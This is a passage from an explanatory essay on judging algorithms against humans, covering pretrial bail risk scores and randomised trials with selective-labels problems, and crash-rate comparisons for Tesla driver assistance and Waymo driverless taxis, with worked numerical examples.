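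Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. He scored the results by combining the failure rate among released people with the share of people detained, and assumed the worst about the missing outcomes. If the algorithm decided only the cases at the high and low ends of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, the score was never worse than under the judges and improved by up to 20%. If it decided every case, the score could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight he gave detention.

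A worst case is not a forecast, so full automation might still do better than these judges. But a cautious court could reasonably forbid overrides at the two extremes and leave the middle to judges. Rambachan and Ludwig describe automation as a thought exercise and expect judges to keep the final say, with the algorithm assisting them. (A court can test whether such assistance helps by randomising which judges or cases receive it.)

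### Judges who override a risk score

The New York studies compare judges with an algorithm that the judges did not have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, instead studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and could override it. These judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk score.

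For each judge, the researchers estimated how much misconduct (failure to appear or arrest for a new crime) there would have been if the court had released the same number of people strictly by score. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people will do exactly as well as it does in this comparison. If she disagrees with it about who is risky, she will do better or worse depending on how good her predictions are.

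Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes by extrapolating across judges. In an invented example, a judge who releases 70% of defendants below a certain score sees misconduct by 10% of those released. The rate is 11% for a judge who releases 80% and 12% for one who releases 90%. Extending this trend gives 13% for a judge who releases everyone. No judge did, so the last step is partly a guess, but the results were similar when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants.

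Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants with similar records. They seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The extra detentions didn't detectably reduce misconduct. The judges' reaction resembles the outcome bias that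 Baron and Hershey found in students, except that here one defendant's bad outcome affected decisions about others.

So a court that banned all overrides would reduce misconduct on average, but it would lose what its best judges know. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the right policy depends on the judge. That is hard to apply because the better judges had similar experience, politics and demographics to the others, and the only notable difference was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. A court would have to estimate each judge's record by the same extrapolation, and some judges would rank in the top tenth by luck. It could also try teaching the others to consider the factors the better judges use, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail.

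### Newer results on selective labels

These studies all depend on judges who differ in leniency. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what a court can conclude without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. They describe an algorithm by its error rate for each of two groups of people and the difference between the groups on some measure of fairness, such as the share detained. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative improves one of these three numbers without making another worse.

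Missing outcomes make both the algorithm's error rates and the frontier uncertain. Bounding each separately would be too pessimistic, because a detained person who would have failed counts as a failure for every algorithm that would release him. Liu and colleagues therefore compare algorithms under the same set of possible outcomes, which is sometimes enough to reject the current algorithm.

Suppose a court's algorithm recommends releasing 100 people with one kind of record and detaining 100 with another, all from the same group, but judges don't always follow it. In the first hundred, 60 people failed to return to court, 30 returned and judges detained 10. In the second hundred, 5 failed to return, 75 returned and judges detained 20. Whatever the detained people would have done, the algorithm's recommendations are wrong for at least 60 people in the first hundred and 75 in the second, or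 135 in total. Reversing the recommendations would produce at most 40 errors in the first hundred and 25 in the second, or 65 in total, with the same number of people recommended for detention. If an algorithm is off the frontier for every possible set of missing outcomes, Liu and colleagues can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

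The result is a limited guide to bail. It rests on treating a needless detention and a missed hearing as equally bad, which many courts would reject, and Liu and colleagues are still preparing applications to real data. They also show that the frontier can be estimated exactly if outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded facts, but side information makes that assumption fail.

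A hospital study shows how badly a model can fail on people excluded from its training data by an earlier decision. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on heart tracings from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted who would go on to have a stent or bypass. Among tested patients, they gave a higher risk to a patient who had either procedure than to one who had neither 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they gave a higher risk to a patient who later had a major cardiac event than to one who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

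This happens because doctors usually test a patient with a normal tracing only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, normal tracings therefore go together with hidden disease, and the models learn this false pattern. The two groups had different outcome measures, which could explain part of the drop. But models trained only on kinds of heart attack that are visible in the tracing still ranked patients correctly 68% to 71% of the time. Bail data could have a similar problem. If judges release people with long records only when something in court reassures them, an algorithm trained on released people will underestimate the risk of others with long records.

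Retraining doesn't necessarily correct such errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only the tenth who have a certain trait. Retraining on those loans pushes the model's predicted risk for the other nine tenths as high as it can go. The paper's method limits such errors by using worst-case bounds for the rejected applicants. A court that let an algorithm decide every case would face the same problem, and it would also lose the disagreements between judges that let researchers estimate the missing outcomes.

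### What else a court should weigh

All the bail studies judge decisions mainly by missed hearings and new arrests, and some critics reject that standard. Julia Dressel, who has studied criminal risk scores, told Yale Scientific that pretrial decisions "shouldn't be based on someone's risk", because nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial. A milder objection is that risk matters but so does the harm of detention. An algorithm that swaps 100 detained people for 100 others keeps the number in jail the same but could do more harm if more of the newly detained have children or jobs.

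Defenders of the studies can reply that the law often rules out other aims. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, so a judge who detains someone for refusing to admit guilt is breaking the rules. The results were also similar within groups defined by race, age, education and charge severity, so special treatment of one group is less likely to explain them.

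Some of the judges' other aims may also be hard to defend. Albright (2024) studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from some of the blame if the defendant goes on to commit a violent crime. The public can blame a judge for that crime, but nobody can identify a particular detained person who would have come back to court. Selective labels therefore give judges a reason to detain too many people, and make it hard for researchers to tell whether they do.

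The reply is convincing where the law tells judges to consider only risk, and better data on the harm of detention would partly answer the milder objection. Neither point answers Dressel, because if it is wrong to jail people on a forecast, making the forecast more accurate doesn't change that. Reforms passed in 2019 moved New York some way towards her view by ending money bail for most nonviolent charges. Rambachan and Ludwig caution that their results predate those reforms, and that researchers still need to find out how far the results apply to New York judges' current decisions.

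## Bail in Dane County: what a randomised trial can show

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers chose at random whether the judge saw an algorithm's advice, whereas researchers in New York relied on which judge a defendant happened to draw. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a trial can show when many outcomes are missing. It can measure how much advice changes a judge's error rate, but can only give a range for how well an algorithm would do alone.

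### The score and the trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It uses nine facts about a person, mostly from the criminal record, and age is the only demographic one. The PSA rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of arrest for a violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own formula for turning these scores into a recommendation.

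The researchers reduced the decision to either a signature bond, which lets a person go home without paying anything, or cash bail, which requires a deposit first. This choice doesn't fully determine who is in jail, because some people pay the deposit, and some with signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA in a random half of hearings. The judge (in Dane County, a court official called a commissioner) always made the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. In this sample, 18% of people missed a court date, 25% were arrested for a new crime and 5% for a new violent crime.

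| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it (95% interval about 1.7 to 9.5). They set cash bail about equally often without the PSA (25.2% of cases) and with it (25.6%). So the PSA seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how many people got it.

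### Why the missing outcomes cancel out

A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses a hearing, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have returned on a signature bond. Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem), so nobody can calculate how often judges err.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the difference between the two groups' error rates can still be calculated. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each group, and call a signature bond "release". Let u be the unknown number of people in the first group who got cash bail but would have returned if released.

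| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and fail to return | 150 | 140 |
| Released and return | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail, would have returned | u | u − 20 |
| Cash bail, would have failed to return | 250 − u | 260 − u |
| Errors | 150 + u | 120 + u |

Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups contain the same number who would return if released, apart from random variation. In the first group that number is 600 + u. In the second group, 620 of these people were released, so the other u − 20 must be among those with cash bail. Subtracting one group's errors from the other's cancels u and shows that advice prevents 30 errors per 1,000 people. The judge's error rate without advice could be anywhere from 17% to 40%, but advice lowers it by 3 percentage points wherever it falls in that range.

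The same argument works if the two errors aren't equally bad. Let a wrong release cost 1 and a needless cash bail cost w. Write F for the share of people whom the judge releases and who fail, G for the share whom she releases and who do well, and use the subscripts 1 and 0 for the groups with and without advice. The change in expected loss from advice is then

(F₁ − F₀) − w(G₁ − G₀).

Every term in the formula is observable. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, shows that a court can also calculate it from two figures that evaluators already use: the share of people released and the share who are released and then fail. If advice leaves the release rate unchanged, the formula becomes (1 + w)(F₁ − F₀), so w can't change which arrangement is better. Release rates in Dane County were almost the same, 74.8% and 74.4%, so the comparison there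 depends almost entirely on how released people behaved.

The method works whatever side information judges use, even if researchers don't know about it.

### No detectable gain from showing the score

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant overall effect of the PSA on judges' error rates for any of the three outcomes, since all the 95% intervals include zero. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes the error rate as unchanged.

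The trial could easily have missed a useful gain, though. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the outcome, and adjusting for recorded facts would reduce it only somewhat. Agreement rose by 5.6 points. If the PSA changed only that share of decisions, and every change corrected an error, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 points, which the analysis could barely have detected.

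These are also interim data. *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* states that the researchers had only half of the observations and half of the follow-up period, and that they used the data to illustrate methods rather than to draw substantive conclusions. The published abstract reports findings about judges and algorithms without this warning.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got signature bonds when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Most of the drop was offset by more use of cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in the PSA group were arrested for a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers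 also found no significant differences in missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the PSA predicts poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed hearings only slightly more often than people with low scores. This comparison includes only people who spent at least one day out of jail before their cases ended, so selective labels may make the score look less useful than it is. The second explanation is that cash bail does little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

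Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the trial's findings in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

### Bounds on the score acting alone

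The trial did not directly test delegating bail decisions to the PSA, because no group had its bail set by the PSA alone. But researchers can calculate the PSA's recommendation for everyone and compare it with the judge's decision. When the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree.

Among the 943 people whose judge didn't see the PSA, there were two kinds of disagreement:

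- The judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. Their outcomes are known. Call the number who failed f.
- The judge set cash bail for 89 people for whom the PSA recommended release. Call the number who would have failed if released g, which could be anything from 0 to 89.

In the first set, the PSA is wrong about 195 − f people and the judge is wrong about f. In the second set, the PSA is wrong about g and the judge is wrong about 89 − g. Across both sets, the PSA makes 106 − 2f + 2g more errors than the judge.

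The paper gives intervals for this comparison only in its charts, but an example shows how the calculation works. If the 195 people missed hearings at the sample's overall rate of 18%, f is 35, and the PSA would make 36 more errors than the judge under the most favourable assumption about the 89 and 214 more under the least favourable. Its error rate would be 3.8 to 22.7 percentage points higher.

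The width of this range is (1 + w) times the share of people who got cash bail from the judge when the PSA recommended release. With equal weights, that is twice 9.4%, or about 19 percentage points. The range would be narrower if the judge and the PSA agreed on more of the people the PSA recommends releasing. It doesn't widen when the judge releases people for whom the PSA recommends cash bail, because their outcomes after release are known.

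Having two groups narrows the range further. Suppose an algorithm would release 640 of every 1,000 people. Without advice, the judge releases 540 of the 640, of whom 80 fail and 460 return. With advice, she releases 570, of whom 75 fail and 495 return. Because the groups are alike, at least 80 of the 640 would fail if released and at least 495 would return, which leaves 65 outcomes unknown. The group without advice would leave 100 unknown on its own, and the group with advice would leave 70. D'Amour explains that researchers can't count everyone released in either group because they don't know how much the two sets of releases overlap. Nobody saw how the judge would have decided the same case both with and without advice.

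### A harsher decision-maker makes more errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would set unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge. The two didn't differ clearly in how often they would wrongly release someone. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, the PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher for violent crime.

The comparison depends on w, which is how bad a needless cash bail is relative to a wrong release. The evidence favours the judge over the PSA on missed hearings only if w is at least 1.63, and on violent crime if w is at least 0.35. The 2024 introduction also reports a significantly higher error rate for missed hearings, but the 1.63 threshold implies that this result is inconclusive when the two errors are weighted equally. The researchers tried values of w from 0.01 to 100 and found no clear evidence for the PSA at any of them.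 For white defendants and for women, the comparison was inconclusive on missed hearings and new crime.

So the trial is inconclusive for someone who considers a violent crime ten times as bad as a needless cash bail, because w is then 0.1. Equal weights are hard to defend for this outcome. If 5% of people would be arrested for violence when released, releasing everyone would be wrong in 5% of cases, while setting cash bail for 25% of people would be wrong in at least 20% of cases. With equal weights, the county should therefore replace both the judge and the PSA with a rule that releases everyone. The judge may also have set bail because she expected a missed hearing, which counts as an error when the researchers look only at violence.

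Much of the PSA's disadvantage comes from its harshness. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, compared with the judge's 25%. In their New York study, by contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people jailed constant in their comparison and asked whether an algorithm could better choose whom to jail. The Dane County analysis tests the PSA together with the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations, so a more lenient formula using the same scores might do better. The county could check this with the existing data, because the bounds work for any rule researchers can apply to the records.

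### Llama 3 as the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this flexibility to test Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Their prompt gave it the role of a judge in Dane County, listed the facts that go into the PSA, and asked it to choose release or cash bail for each person and explain the choice. It was told to choose release if the risk of unnecessary jail was too high and cash bail if the risk of a missed hearing or new crime was too high. They set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt.

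Llama 3 would have set needless cash bail much more often than the judge, in the full sample and in every subgroup, and its overall error rate was higher. In most comparisons, Llama 3 and the judge did not differ significantly in wrong releases.

This result covers one model and one prompt. The prompt left the meaning of "too high" up to Llama 3 and didn't include how often people in Dane County return to court. A designer could instead ask for a probability and apply the county's own cutoff. Llama 3 is also old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

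### When to show the score, and when to follow it

The PSA could help in some cases even if it doesn't help on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore looked for two rules based on the PSA's three scores, with new crime as the outcome.

The first rule determines when a judge sees the PSA. The cancellation argument gives the effect of showing it on expected loss for each combination of scores, and the judge should see the PSA where it lowers that loss. The researchers considered only rules that change in one direction as scores rise, so a court couldn't, for example, show the PSA at scores of 3 and 5 but hide it at 4. The best rule shows the PSA only when the scores for missed hearings and new crime are both fairly high and the violence flag is present. It lowers the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

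The second rule determines when to follow the PSA, in effect delegating the decision to it. The effect of following it is known only within bounds, so the researchers assume the worst about the missing outcomes. For example, the court should follow the PSA in a type of case where doing so would change the error rate by between −8 and −1 points, but the judge should decide if the range is −8 to +2. The resulting rule again selects people with high scores and a violence flag, and its guaranteed gain is only 0.4 points.

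Both gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, particularly as the researchers searched many possible rules for the best one. The second rule also favours the judge by design. A county that already let the PSA decide would, with the same caution, keep the PSA whenever the range included zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention an alternative, minimising the largest possible regret, which would treat the judge and the PSA more evenly.

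### Defendants who hear about the score

The cancellation argument works only if showing the judge the PSA affects defendants' behaviour solely through the choice between release and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore assume that defendants don't know whether the judge saw it.

That wasn't always true. *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, from PBS Wisconsin and Urban Milwaukee, describes a hearing at which the commissioner told a defendant that he would order a signature bond and "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Defence lawyers also saw the PSA and could have told their clients. If hearing about the score led 10 more people in 1,000 to return to court, the reduction in the invented trial would be 20 errors instead of 30. It seems unlikely that many people responded this way, but an effect of that size would matter because the estimates are so close to zero.

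Supervision may be a bigger problem. The full recommendation also covers how closely officials should supervise someone, and judges can order monitoring or drug tests along with a signature bond. If judges who saw the PSA supervised risky people more closely and more of them returned to court as a result, the analysis would wrongly attribute the improvement to better choices about whom to release. Judges might also learn to guess the score when they couldn't see it, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect.

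### A newer trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The trial again randomised whether judges saw the score. These judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. When they did not see the score, they set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases. Seeing the score made them more lenient, raising the share of people released without cash bail from about 18% to 24%.

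With that much disagreement, the bounds are almost useless, because the one-group formula gives a range of about 105 percentage points for the difference between the PSA and the judge. Imai and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption, that once the case files are taken into account, a judge's choice is unrelated to how the person would behave. Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the officers' written accounts of the arrests. That makes the assumption believable in Utah, but it would be much less so in Dane County, where the judge meets the defendant.

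The assumption also lets them consider what cash bail achieves. The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, even if that person would also misbehave on cash bail. Imai and colleagues distinguish people whose crimes cash bail would prevent from those who would offend either way, those who would offend in neither case, and those whom cash bail would push into crime. Whether judges do better with the PSA depends on how a court weighs these outcomes. The more harm a court attributes to cash bail itself, the more the evidence favours showing judges the PSA, as one would expect, since the PSA makes them more lenient.

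Neither bail trial randomised whether the judge or the algorithm decides. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that researchers could add a group in which the algorithm decides, but the law may require a human judge. Such comparisons are easier where less is at stake. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared how well human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams checked whether social science results can be reproduced.

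A court could learn how the PSA would perform on its own without letting it decide every case. The only missing outcomes are for people the PSA recommends releasing and the judge doesn't, who made up 9.4% of cases in Dane County when judges decided without the PSA. If the court released a random half of them, it could estimate how many of the whole group would fail, and nobody would face cash bail because of an algorithm. The judge would have to accept releasing some people she considers too risky.

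## Driver assistance and driverless taxis: comparing crash rates

Someone could record whether a car crashes on each mile it drives, whereas a court never learns what the people it detains would have done if released. But crash rates are hard to compare because software and people drive different miles. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a driver watches the road and can switch the system on or off at any moment. In a driverless taxi, nobody sits behind the wheel, so the passenger decides only whether to take the trip.

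### Easy roads and hard roads

Drivers tend to use assistance where driving is easy and take over when it gets hard. Suppose a system has a higher crash rate than an unaided driver both on motorways and in towns. The rates below are per million miles.

| | Motorways | Towns | Share of miles on motorways | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance on | 1.2 | 5.0 | 90% | 1.58 |
| Driver unaided | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.10 |

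The last column weights each crash rate by the share of miles driven on that kind of road: (0.9 × 1.2) + (0.1 × 5) = 1.58 with assistance on, and (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 4) = 3.1 with it off. Switching assistance on raises the risk on both kinds of road, yet the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 633,000 miles between crashes with it on and 323,000 with it off, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

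A fair comparison of assisted and unaided driving uses the same mix of roads for both. On the mix that unaided drivers travel, cars using driver assistance would have 3.86 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.1 for unaided drivers. On the mix where people actually use assistance, unaided drivers would have 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.58 for cars using assistance.

Comparing crash rates separately for motorways and towns can still mislead, because drivers also choose when to use assistance within a journey. Suppose 90% of town miles are easy, with 2 crashes per million miles, and 10% are hard, with 22, whether the driver or the system is in control. The average is 4. If drivers always take over for the hard miles, assistance has a crash rate of 2 in towns, half the average, although it drives no better than they do.

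### What Tesla publishes

Tesla reports how far its cars travel between collisions with FSD (Supervised), an assistance system that still needs an attentive driver. It compares this with Teslas that people drive themselves and with an estimated US average. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives these figures for the comparison groups:

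| | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas driven by hand, active safety on | Over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven by hand, no active safety | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| US drivers overall | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the US average. If Full Self-Driving (FSD) were exactly as safe as these manually driven cars, it would still look more than three times as safe as the average driver.

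Tesla builds the US average from federal mileage data and a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. The federal data don't separate highways from other roads as Tesla does, so Tesla applies the split from its own manually driven cars. As a result, those cars appear to have fewer crashes than the average by the same factor on both kinds of road, even if the true factors differ. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman examined claims such as "7x fewer major collisions" and concluded that the data show nothing useful.

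Tesla considers the comparison with its own hand-driven cars the most valid one. It is certainly better, because it uses similar cars and the same recording equipment, but drivers still choose when to use the system. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard narrows the comparison further, to lane changes on highways, and reports 99% fewer minor collisions with FSD than in hand-driven Teslas with active safety. Part of that reduction may be a real benefit, if the software waits for more room in traffic, but part may also come from drivers taking over for the awkward lane changes. We can't tell from the reduction alone how much each contributes.

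In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) tried to correct Tesla's earlier crash figures for Autopilot, its older assistance system. He used a study of everyday driving in the same models to estimate how much of the mileage was on freeways, and ownership surveys to adjust for drivers' ages. Tesla's figures implied that cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often than cars with only simpler safety features, but the difference shrank to 10% after he corrected for freeway driving. Correcting for age raised the reported crash rates by 11%, because Tesla owners include fewer people from the age groups that crash most. Goodall couldn't compare Teslas with the general public because Tesla hadn't made clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

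This is the road-mix problem in real data, though the correction relies on a separate sample of drivers and can't account for takeovers within a road type. The raw comparison is still published. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 without. The trend over time is also hard to follow because Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 to fit new categories, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes.

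### Crashes just after a takeover

If a driver grabs the wheel just before impact, the driver-assistance system switches off before the car crashes. Tesla therefore counts a collision against the system if it was on at any point in the previous five seconds. Tesla's *Safety Score*, which rates drivers for insurance, likewise omits from a driver's record the five seconds after the system switches off.

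US regulators use a longer window than Tesla's five seconds. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automation. According to the Department of Transportation, this covers any system in use within 30 seconds before the crash. Suppose drivers who use assistance have 100 crashes: 60 with the system on or switched off less than five seconds earlier, 15 between five and thirty seconds after switching it off, and 25 later than that. Tesla would attribute 60 of these crashes to the system, while the federal rule would cover 75.

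Neither window establishes whether the software caused a crash. If the software stops the car in a live lane and the driver takes over, another car may hit it ten seconds later, and Tesla's rule would miss that crash. If a driver switches the software off to leave the motorway, then runs a red light twenty seconds later and crashes, the federal rule would count the crash even though the software had nothing to do with it. Neither rule counts the times a driver takes over and prevents a crash. The published rates therefore describe the software and an attentive driver together, and the software alone could be much worse.

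The federal reports have other gaps. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) points out that companies don't have to report mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. NHTSA says companies have sometimes labelled driver assistance as driverless technology and vice versa. Several companies may also report the same crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records of highly automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in force since June 2025, raised the reporting threshold closer to the one police use for ordinary crashes, but it didn't add a requirement to report mileage.

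### Waymo's driverless taxis

Takeovers are not a problem for driverless taxis, because the passenger can't take the wheel. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, also publishes its mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo's own researchers, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, and sorts crashes into 11 types. The difference was largest for collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% rarer than for human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag went off were 91% rarer (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly rarer.

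Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, so their study is an independent check. It has not yet been through peer review. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024, and compares them with 222 billion miles by human drivers, leaving out freeways. These are some of the results, again per million miles:

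| Crashes | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car ran into the back | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
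| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Waymo's overall crash rate is 68% lower than that of human drivers. There is too little evidence to draw any conclusion about cyclists or about Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher but was based on two crashes.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*, objected to the sample size, which was 50 million Waymo miles against 222 billion human miles. But the precision of the ratio depends almost entirely on the smaller number of crashes. With n Waymo crashes, the 95% interval runs roughly from the ratio divided by e^(1.96/√n) to the ratio multiplied by it. For n = 64 that factor is 1.28, which gives 0.25 to 0.40. For the three cyclist crashes it is 3.1. Waymo correctly makes the same reply in the notes to its online safety data. Narrowing these intervals would take more Waymo miles,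 since more human miles would add very little precision.

### Which bumps count as crashes

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on which incidents count. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that cause real damage. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, they answered "yes" for 25 and "maybe" for 39, and counted both.

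Counting only the 25 crashes would put Waymo at 0.5 per million miles, 88% below human drivers. Counting all 372 would put it at 7.4, or 83% above them, but would compare a total that includes scratches with one limited to police-reported crashes. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out (45%), which seems unlikely.

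Still, the companies write these accounts themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify the accounts in the federal data. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model concluded this from the text in only 7. Human readers could be misled in the same way. Jang therefore used the points of contact instead, and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit other vehicles about 0.12 times as often as other vehicles hit them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Among human drivers that ratio is 1. The ratio in the table above is similar, at 2 to 13, or 0.15, so the result does not depend on the companies' wording.

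The crash rate of Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, relative to human drivers, can depend heavily on the benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. Human drivers would have had about 4 by one estimate and 1.6 by another, so the taxis crashed either 3.5 or almost 9 times as often. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the 95% interval around 14 crashes runs from about 8 to 23, above both estimates. But if only 22% of the crashes were serious enough to call the police about, the share Teoh and colleagues found across companies, about 3 would be left. Tesla's share is probably higher, because the threshold for reporting a crash had risen by the time of its crashes.

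### Matching the benchmark to the roads

A city's average crash rate is a poor benchmark for driverless taxis, which drive more of their miles downtown than residents do. If residents have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown, their citywide rate is 2.8. A taxi fleet that drives 60% of its miles downtown should instead be compared with a rate of 4.4, which is what residents would have if they split their miles the same way. A fleet with a rate of 3 would therefore seem less safe than residents if compared with the city average, even though its rate is lower than theirs for the same mix of driving.

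Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small cells and weighting human crash rates by the miles its cars drive in each. It limits the human data to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It also leaves out freeways, for which Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) provide separate benchmarks. The weighting matters a lot. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's early test area in San Francisco was safer for human drivers than the county average, but that the streets it used after its commercial launch were over 30% more dangerous than average.

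Teoh and colleagues don't weight by neighbourhood or adjust their total for the mix of cities. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, while human drivers' miles were spread differently. Weighting the published human crash rates by Waymo's mix of cities lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to about 3.84 crashes per million miles. This barely changes the comparison, as Waymo's rate is then 67% lower instead of 68%.

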